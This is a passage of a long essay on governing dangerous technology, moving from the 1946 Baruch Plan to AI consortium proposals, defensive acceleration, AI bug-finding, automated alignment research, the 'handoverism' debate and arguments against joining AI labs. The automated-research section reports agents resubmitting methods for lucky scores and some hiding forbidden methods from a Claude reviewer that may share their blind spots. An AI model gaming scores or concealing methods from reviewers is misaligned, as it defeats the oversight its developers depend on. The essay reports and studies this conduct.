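President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the choice largely to Baruch's standing with Congress and conservatives. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and Truman soon regretted appointing him.

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), a speech given on 14 June, kept the idea of an international authority in charge of dangerous activities, but Baruch considered punishment central. He wanted governments to agree in advance on severe penalties for illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing the authority's property, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted no veto for a country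 that broke its promise on atomic weapons, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year. The original report, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Several Americans thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the Security Council veto. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, and even to declare war, whatever the Council did. Acheson largely agreed. But Baruch had told the public that the veto issue was crucial, which left him little room to compromise.

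The order of the steps probably mattered more. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate control system was working. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had also left the date open, and had reassured American readers that their country would be well placed if the plan broke down. Baruch's version called for an early survey of Soviet uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process without losing much. Wallace complained at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

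Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with almost the reverse. He proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing bombs within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Americans would therefore have to disarm before they could find out whether anybody was cheating.

Some of the Soviet objections had merit. Inspectors who mapped Soviet plants and mines would also have produced a list of targets, and some American generals favoured a preventive attack. The United States and its friends dominated the United Nations, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. *Pravda* asked why the Americans should keep making bombs through most of the transition.

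Ten of the commission's members voted in favour on 31 December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union. OSTI's *international control*, a history page from the American energy department, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Could it have worked?

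Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes were each enough to bring about the failure. By the end of August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Many American officials were no keener on an agreement. They saw the bomb as a cheap counter to the Soviet army and assumed that Soviet industry was too backward to build one for years.

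Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and anything less would have left the Americans unsure whether the Soviets were complying. Better briefings and a more tactful negotiator wouldn't have solved this problem, and more goodwill might not have either. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in remote circumstances, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two countries having equal nuclear and conventional forces.

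I would not read this as proof that shared ownership can't work, since nobody got as far as trying it. 

It does count against the hope that governments will pool a technology simply because it terrifies them. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that this is a single case, better for learning how such negotiations go wrong than for estimating how often they do. They also find it encouraging that a proposal most officials would normally have laughed at became American policy within a year of Hiroshima.

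Campaigners and writers on AI draw different lessons. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for future agreements that make it easier for them to do so.

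### The versions proposed for AI

The mildest proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and run together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has argued for an international research effort of this kind on the most advanced systems, with a separate body to monitor unsafe projects. A joint laboratory could give safety researchers computing power without making them work for a company. But CERN has no power over physics research elsewhere, and a laboratory modelled on it would not stop the race between companies and might even join it.

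Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). They proposed that a consortium of states be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build narrower systems. Of the AI proposals, this is the closest to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which also reserved the dangerous activities for one shared owner and left the rest open.

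Others want a single government to run the work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would end up running a project to build superintelligence, and argued that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. He thought China could too easily steal from private laboratories, and that an elected government with courts and a military chain of command was a safer owner than a chief executive. The project would be publicly owned but not shared between countries, and most of the people the technology might harm would have no vote in choosing the government that ran it.

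In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against an American project. They said its supporters assume that rivals will accept either permanent American dominance or the risk of a catastrophe, when those rivals could act to prevent both. A huge computing centre is hard to hide, and China could spy on it, sabotage its training runs or, in the extreme, attack the site. A project meant to make America secure could therefore start the conflict it was supposed to avoid. The objection depends on rivals noticing in time and being able to do enough damage. It also applies to a private company with a large lead, so it is an objection to one country trying to win. It would mostly not apply to a project that included China.

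Governments have been more cautious than any of these writers. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched a year later, used the same comparison, but it directs the energy department to build AI tools for science with federal data and the national laboratories' computers. The European Commission has used the CERN comparison for schemes that pool computing power and researchers. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and the United Nations agreed the following month to set up a scientific panel on AI. None of these measures gives a public body the sole right to build advanced AI.

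### What shared ownership would need

An AI authority would need a physical input it could control, as uranium is for nuclear weapons. The usual candidate is the large collection of specialised chips on which developers train frontier models. If only the authority were allowed to run a very large training centre, any other such centre would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. But Zaidi and Dafoe judge that governments can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry than they could AI's, and AI is already in wide commercial use. Whenever researchers found a way to train the same model with fewer chips, the authority would also have to restrict smaller computers or accept that some dangerous work was beyond its control.

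Agreement would also have to come before any side had a decisive lead. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't, so any order of steps towards international control favoured one of them. An earlier agreement would have avoided this, but Hiroshima was much of the reason people took international control seriously. Supporters of an AI authority face the same timing problem. Governments may not see why they should give anything up until there is a disaster or a startling advance, and by then whoever is ahead may see no reason to share.

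Even with both of these, somebody would have to control the owner. The consultants of 1946 suggested that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the authority roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The Soviets replied that this meant American control. Selznick's account of Lilienthal's own Tennessee Valley Authority gives another reason for doubt, since powerful local interests gained a large say over a body meant to serve the public.

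With AI the danger is greater, because a government that owned the only advanced systems might no longer need much cooperation from its citizens. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems able to do these jobs could let a very small group seize power, or let an elected leader keep it. If there are several competing developers, people can at least turn to another when one abuses its position.

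Aschenbrenner answers that leaving AI with companies concentrates power too, in the hands of people nobody elected. That is a fair point against trusting the companies, but it doesn't make a national project safe. A government project would need outsiders with the power to stop it and to inspect what its systems had been trained to do and whose instructions those systems followed. An international project might divide that power among its members, as the consultants hoped to divide the atomic plants. This division would be harder to maintain than that of the plants, because a member that wanted to break away could copy a trained model without seizing a building.

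## The case for acquiring it as a defence

If no public body can keep a dangerous technology to itself, hostile or careless people will eventually have it too. Some people conclude that they need the technology themselves to defend against it. They have to get a defence ready in time, but they don't have to win a race or persuade their rivals to behave well.

### Choosing which technology comes first

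The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought that governments and funders could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

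Many technologies help attackers and defenders about equally. Bostrom considered these neutral for security, except when responsible countries develop them, which adds to those countries' lead over possible enemies. Nearly every country and company thinks of itself as responsible, so almost any of them could use this exception to justify joining.

Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which sorts protective technologies by how they work. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, a defensive one limits the harm it does, and a substitute provides the same benefit at less risk. For a nuclear reactor, these might be a containment building, iodine tablets for people living nearby, and a wind farm.

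The general argument supports a great deal of protective work that involves no dangerous capability. Wind farms can be built without bombs, and an air filter can remove viruses that its designers have never handled. The argument justifies acquiring a dangerous capability only where the defence can't be built without it.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He said that the "d" could also stand for "decentralized" or "differential". Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wanted faster technological progress almost everywhere. Buterin agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it also harms people, but he cared about its direction as well as its speed. Unchained quotes his complaint that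 both sides of the AI debate had too many plans that would give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

Buterin judges a technology by whether it makes it easier to attack people or easier for people to protect themselves, preferably without depending on a powerful central body. He would speed up air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines, cryptography, software that can be mathematically proved correct, and tools that let the public add corrections to misleading posts. He is much more wary of superintelligent AI.

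Some readers replied that these defences wouldn't be ready if such AI arrived within a few years. In his 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could switch off only its rivals' machines.

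His test is easiest to apply to something like an air filter, which is nearly useless to an attacker, and harder to apply to an AI model that finds flaws in software, because attackers and defenders can both use it. A company that keeps such a model for a chosen group of defenders may be acting sensibly, but it also asks everyone else to trust a small group with a powerful weapon.

### Studying pathogens to prepare vaccines

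Vaccine research gives the argument some of its best support. After a deadly coronavirus called MERS appeared in 2012, American researchers studied the spike protein it uses to enter cells and learned how to hold the protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. When Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid virus in January 2020, vaccine designers could apply the same method within days. The work depended on close study of a dangerous family of viruses, but the researchers didn't have to make any of them more dangerous.

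Keeping a virus that no longer circulates is harder to justify. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but one American and one Russian laboratory still hold the official stocks. Supporters of keeping them argued that secret stocks might exist elsewhere and that researchers needed the live virus to develop drugs. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018. The stocks helped, because scientists had tested the drug on the smallpox virus in cell cultures. But they perhaps helped less than supporters implied, because the main evidence that the drug worked came from animals infected with related viruses.

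The laboratory that wants to hire Ana is making a virus spread more easily. Its scientists hope to learn which mutations to watch for in nature and to start on a vaccine before those mutations appear.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* extends the reasoning to AI. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or a universal vaccine, so a ban on advanced AI could prevent the cure as well as the threat. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions, so the vaccine makers would need a long head start.

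### Finding software flaws before attackers do

In software, defenders often need the attacker's skills. Both look for the same mistakes in the same code, and the surest way to show that a flaw matters is to build a working attack.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave around 40 organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI followed within days with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's scheme as built around individual defenders vetted by the company. Both companies hoped to give defenders time to fix flaws before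 attackers had similar models.

Glasswing's partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 serious flaws. Outside security firms checked a large sample of these and confirmed about nine in ten.

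These figures count flaws, and we don't know how many attacks the repairs prevented. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. The danger seems to have been real, although some sceptics said the talk of a model too dangerous to release was marketing. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

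### Using AI to do AI safety research

AI models already help build their successors, so safety research could fall behind if only humans do it. Anthropic raised this problem in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) and asked whether models could also help with alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

That August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported an experiment on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could then read the other agents'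 results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how far training closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, training that raised a model's honesty from 40% of cases to 91% would score 85%. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, against 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine the several tests for each fault, so a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

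The comparison with humans is less impressive than it sounds, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. The difference in cost may be more important. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees.

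Another experiment came closer to testing what the defensive argument requires, that a weaker AI can make a stronger one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but a few tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. The researchers reported none of the resulting methods as a success. But the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was also Claude, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that Claude tends to miss.

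The word "well-characterized" in the title (missing from the version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog) matters because people had already identified these ten faults and built ways to measure them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (2026) worry more about the judgements that nobody can score, such as whether a test measures what matters and how much a pile of results proves. Humans often get these wrong, and an AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice, even if it has no wish to deceive them.

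Combining evidence from several tests is particularly risky. Suppose that five tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If all five rest on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could still be 1 in 10. AI researchers that share training are likely to share assumptions, so a company could collect thousands of reassuring results and learn much less than it thinks.

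### The handoverism dispute

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine ends with humans handing the main responsibility for research to AI systems once the systems outperform them at every relevant task. Critics call a developer's plan to let AI take charge more generally "handoverism". In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. A company that let AI do all its safety research while its executives still signed every decision would have handed over trust but not decisions.

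Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI, and published it as *The Silent Consensus* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought many people in the industry assume that humans will lose their primacy over world affairs, whether or not they welcome it, and he attacked this "silent consensus". People could end up with little authority even if every AI system were well behaved, because each company could have good reasons to delegate one more decision. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* objected that Ball's own remedy would confine knowledge of AI to a trusted few.

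In November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. On 25 November Axios, citing unnamed sources, connected such remarks with Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the claim that some employees associated with Dario Amodei believed humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

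Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he held this view. In a reply reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, however efficient it might be. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where more automation can be worthwhile. He also said Anthropic didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. He urged caution about using AI for alignment research because people may not be able to trust its work.

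The accusation came through anonymous sources, and the executives who benefit from it run competing companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's answer consistent with his earlier public statements. But even if Amodei is sincere, people would still need a way to stay in charge of systems far more capable than they are. Mowshowitz thinks that no company has a workable plan for this, and that every alternative to a handover is worse, except not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to have well-behaved AI systems stay ahead of dangerous ones and keep them in check. This would require limiting the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

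Another critique, Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei and his competitors have already made that decision for everyone else.

### Merging with the technology

Some people hope to defend against a handover by becoming partly machine themselves. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Neuralink in 2016 to connect human brains to computers. In July 2020 he gave its mission statement as "If you can't beat em, join em". Musk has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave humans like pets, and he hopes that a direct connection would let humans keep up.

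His main argument concerns bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a computer. People take in a great deal of information through their eyes but send it out slowly, by speaking or typing. At a conference in Dubai in 2017, he estimated that a person typing on a phone sends about ten bits per second, while a computer can send a trillion. He already regarded phones as extensions of their owners, limited by the slow connection. With a fast enough connection, he thought, AI could become another layer of a person's mind and serve that person's wishes.

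Neuralink's implant is about the size of a large coin and has 1,024 electrodes, which a surgical robot threads into the part of the brain that controls movement. Software learns which signals go with which intended movements. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed below the shoulders. After his operation in January 2024, he could move a cursor, play chess and browse the web by thinking about it. Neuralink reported that he reached eight bits per second in a cursor test, compared with about ten for its engineers using a mouse. By January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials, some of whom could also control a robotic arm. The implants restore lost abilities but do not improve memory or reasoning.

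A faster connection may not help much if the brain is the slow part. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people think and act at around ten bits per second, whatever the task. A good typist, for example, manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries roughly one bit of information because the surrounding letters make it easy to guess. Zheng and Meister expect a brain implant to run into the same limit, and suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead. Bostrom similarly noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the eye already sends data to the brain much faster than the brain can interpret it.

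Even an excellent connection between a person and an AI would not remove the difference in their abilities. Suppose the AI compares a thousand plans in the time its human partner takes to understand one. She can slow it down while she checks its work, or approve plans she hasn't understood. She would face the handover problem again, inside her own head. Buterin thinks some kind of merging may be the most natural way for people to keep real influence in a world with superintelligence. But ForkLog quotes him as calling it "incredibly unstable" when such AI submits to human hosts, as it does in some science fiction.

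### When defence gains more than attack

All these proposals depend on the work helping defence more than attack. Software is the clearest example of this problem, because announcing a repair also shows attackers where to look.

Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 servers and there is a 20% chance that attackers would find it unaided. If defenders never look for it, 200 servers are exposed on average. If defenders find and announce it, and the owners of 900 servers install the repair before attackers arrive, only 100 remain exposed. But if the owners of only 700 servers act in time, 300 remain exposed, and the search has done more harm than good. On these simple assumptions, looking for a flaw helps when the share of servers left unrepaired is smaller than the chance that attackers would have found it anyway.

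Both numbers were probably high in October 2026, when researchers using AI found two severe flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Two security groups had found the flaws independently, according to Sundararajan's *Black October*, so attackers might well have found them too. The maintainers announced a fix 18 hours in advance. But Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that the details leaked more than 12 hours before the fix was due, after someone accidentally released a video of the attack. The internet company Cloudflare then detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"*. The fix didn't cover older versions of PHP, which volunteers had to patch.

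A restricted release like Glasswing can help defenders by letting large companies repair their own products before anyone announces a flaw. It does less for millions of small websites, whose owners learn about the danger at the same time as the attackers. In biology, defenders start out worse off because nobody has been vaccinated against a new virus when someone releases it. Attackers can also steal or misuse defensive work, as they did with the anthrax letters and leaked American cyber weapons.

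For AI safety research, the question is whether automation speeds up safety more than it speeds up everything else. Chen and colleagues expect many of the harder safety failures to appear only when AI systems work for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow. Feedback on whether a model has become more capable is easier to get. Automated researchers could therefore make AI safer every month while its capabilities improve even faster.

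## The case for refusing and opposing

Most people who refuse to join a dangerous project accept that careful recruits could make parts of it safer, but they object to the other effects of joining. Some make the causal argument that extra talent, money and competition bring the danger sooner. Others make the moral argument that it is wrong to help build something that might kill other people, even if somebody else would build it anyway. Still others make the political argument that experts who join make the technology look acceptable and are no longer free to oppose it. A person can accept any of these arguments and reject the rest.

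### Bringing the danger sooner

In his essay against taking jobs at leading AI companies, Joe Rogero says he thinks their main product is research that makes AI more capable. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety work, but expects a company to use such work to improve its models wherever it can. Even a test for dangerous abilities gives engineers a score to raise if those abilities are also commercially valuable. Rogero argues that a controllable superintelligence would take far more resources to build than one that merely functions, and that the companies spend most of their resources on building one that functions.

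One reader objected that if a company had even a 20% chance of making superintelligence safe, a recruit who raised it to 20.01% would have done something incredible. Another replied that the recruit would also speed up the company, leaving researchers outside the companies less time to solve the problem. If those researchers would have an 80% chance of success given enough time, this reader calculated, the recruit would do no good if the lost time lowered that chance by just 0.0025 percentage points.

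This calculation assumes that the two groups' chances are independent and that one success is enough. The recruit's extra 0.01 points help only in the 20% of cases where the outsiders fail, so they add 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. The outsiders' loss of 0.0025 points matters only in the 80% of cases where the company fails, so it subtracts the same 0.002 points. The first reader thought that no realistic probabilities would make joining harmful, but nobody has measured any of these probabilities. The more a recruit expects outside researchers to succeed eventually, the more harm the recruit should expect from using up their time.

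### Whether safety research does harm

Remmelt Ellen applies the argument to safety research, the work that joiners find easiest to defend. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot catch up with colleagues who keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Methods for inspecting and aligning a model also help to turn it into a product, and a researcher who describes a dangerous capability may give somebody the idea of building it. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work, and those who object can lose their jobs. A visible safety team also helps the company to recruit idealists, lobby politicians and attract customers, which Ellen calls safety-washing.

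80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some of its readers. Its guide is more cautious about such jobs than this reply. Ellen answered that many people who click on the organisation's job advertisements never read the guide. He had asked it to remove several listings, and it removed one.

Another reader asked whether he would prefer these companies to have no safety staff at all. Ellen said it depended on what the staff did. Engineers in established industries start making a machine safe by deciding what it is for, who will use it and where. AI companies sell general-purpose models to almost anyone, so their safety teams start with a much harder problem.

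Ellen describes plausible ways safety research could do harm, but doesn't estimate how much harm it does or how that compares with the benefits. His argument is stronger against research that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use than against research on, say, protecting models from theft.

### Helping to build something that may kill people

The moral argument doesn't depend on what a refusal achieves. If Ana thinks the virus experiments could kill people who never agreed to the risk, she may conclude that she has no right to help with them, even if the laboratory replaces her the next day. Refusers often cite Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project before it had built a bomb.

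AI executives have strengthened this argument with their own estimates. Amodei thinks there is a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), object that he still compared AI models with cars and aeroplanes in testimony to Congress. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the book's website, they argue that observers judge Anthropic against other AI companies, and that nobody in a normal industry would praise a company for restraint while it endangered billions of lives.

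The argument applies less clearly to someone whose whole job is to reduce the risk. A containment officer who can stop an experiment isn't obviously doing the same thing as the scientist who runs it. To condemn the officer too, a refuser has to show that her work helps the experiments continue, perhaps by reassuring the regulator. The moral argument against taking safety jobs therefore depends partly on the causal and political arguments.

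### Making the technology look acceptable

Ellen wants organisations like 80,000 Hours to say openly that work at these companies has turned out badly. He thinks this would do what no single refusal could, which is show a whole community that it may need to restrict the companies. He would even prefer less talented, shadier people to take the jobs, because the companies would then look as dangerous as he believes they are.

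A company that takes safety seriously might mislead the public more than one that doesn't. One participant in the online debate about Anthropic guessed that the company does about three-quarters as much harm per dollar as an average AI company. But they also saw a substantial chance that it does the most harm of all, because its safety work may reassure people enough to prevent good regulation. Anthropic's supporters would say that its warnings have made regulation more likely.

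Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, used to work in environmental policy. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that climate campaigners learned not to let industry control the story, while some people in AI safety still sort the companies into good guys and bad guys.

The insiders can point to some results. Transformer credits people working inside governments with transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Researchers inside the companies won a significant share of computing power for alignment work. But Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the European Union has delayed parts of its act.

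### Is Anthropic an ordinary competitor?

Joiners who accept much of this often make an exception for Anthropic. In November 2025 Mikhail Samin argued that its staff and applicants should treat it as an ordinary company trying to win the AI race. He used public documents and anonymous sources, and made three main complaints:

- The frontier: Dustin Moskovitz and another early investor understood Amodei to have promised that Anthropic wouldn't push AI capabilities forward. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it outperformed rival models. Some employees have said that holding back was only ever a priority, and never an explicit commitment.
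- Pausing: Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Samin found that Anthropic had dropped this promise from later versions without listing the change.
- Lobbying: Anthropic asked Californian legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It didn't want the state to sue companies before a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, because it thought the best safety practices were still unknown. By Samin's count, legislators met five of its nine requests in full and three in part, but it never formally supported the bill.

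Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, agreed that somebody should collect this evidence in one place. But he thought Samin had presented much of it uncharitably and that leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. He wanted to know which standard Anthropic had failed and how other companies compared.

Another commenter found it implausible that Anthropic's leaders were secretly pursuing profit, because the company employs many people who left OpenAI in protest at such behaviour. This commenter expected more ordinary failures, such as biased beliefs about what helps the mission, self-serving accounts that don't feel dishonest to the people giving them, and tasks that nobody gets round to. Samin said this was close to his own view.

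Samin considers the other leading companies worse, so someone could accept his criticism and still prefer to work at Anthropic. But well-meaning leaders whose commitments weaken under pressure need outside checks as much as dishonest leaders do. Samin urges employees to demand such checks or stop making the models more capable.

### If nobody knows how to build it safely

Yudkowsky and Soares think it hardly matters which company is more careful. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, they argue that current methods don't produce AI systems that do what their operators intend. Researchers would normally solve such a problem by trial and error, but an error with superintelligence could kill everyone. The operators at Chernobyl neglected their safety manuals, but they had manuals, and physicists understood the reactor. AI developers have no comparable manual because nobody understands how their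 models work internally well enough to write one.

This claim greatly affects the case for joining, as some invented figures show. Suppose a careless company would cause a catastrophe 50% of the time if it built superintelligence first, and a careful company 30% of the time. Recruits who make the careful company ten percentage points more likely to build it first cut the overall risk by two points. If the risks are instead 99% and 98%, the same recruits cut the overall risk by only a tenth of a point. They could easily cancel out that benefit by making the danger arrive sooner.

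Yudkowsky and Soares also expect competition to reward carelessness. They cite two companies that are still very large: Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

The lack of a safety manual is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident of success, but it doesn't establish Yudkowsky and Soares's view that failure is almost certain. One of Rogero's critics replies that today's models behave better than anyone would have imagined ten years ago. Rogero's defenders answer that companies still can't reliably prevent flattery or jailbreaks, and that more capable systems will need stronger safeguards. But refusers only need to show that careful and careless developers face similar odds of disaster, not that disaster is nearly certain.

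### What opponents would do instead

*Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay by the research group AI Impacts, makes fun of people who spent fifteen years hoping to design a perfectly good, godlike AI and then dismissed an agreement to stop as too ambitious. The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar point to a Canadian parliamentary committee (evidence on openparliament.ca). He thinks the heads of AI companies would like somebody to end the race but wrongly believe nobody can. In his view, governments could slow it drastically by denying every developer large collections of chips.

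Yudkowsky and Soares have published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to show how this might work. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, or 10²³ when developers are improving an existing model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, governments would have to notify a new international agency, which could inspect the data and pause the training. Smaller runs would need no approval.

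Governments would also have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into sites that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so someone with a small hidden cluster couldn't quickly break the ban.

Like the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the draft changes what counts as a violation. The treaty would presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission wanted superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove it. The draft also revives the old argument about the veto. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have only one of the fifteen votes on the agency's council.

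The hardest case is a country that refuses to sign. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead and that a treaty would need real enforcement. The draft treaty would deny such countries AI chips. Its notes compare the danger of one country building superintelligence to that of a large nuclear war, and say other countries should treat it accordingly. Enforcement could therefore start a war, although Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that letting the country continue is worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a more gradual route, with a staged agreement and several ways to find existing chips.

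Rogero recommends that individuals do policy work at organisations such as RAND, a research institute, or at a government AI institute. He suggests that engineers who want technical work consider independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Independent testers still depend on AI companies for permission to examine unreleased models.

### Campaigns and bills

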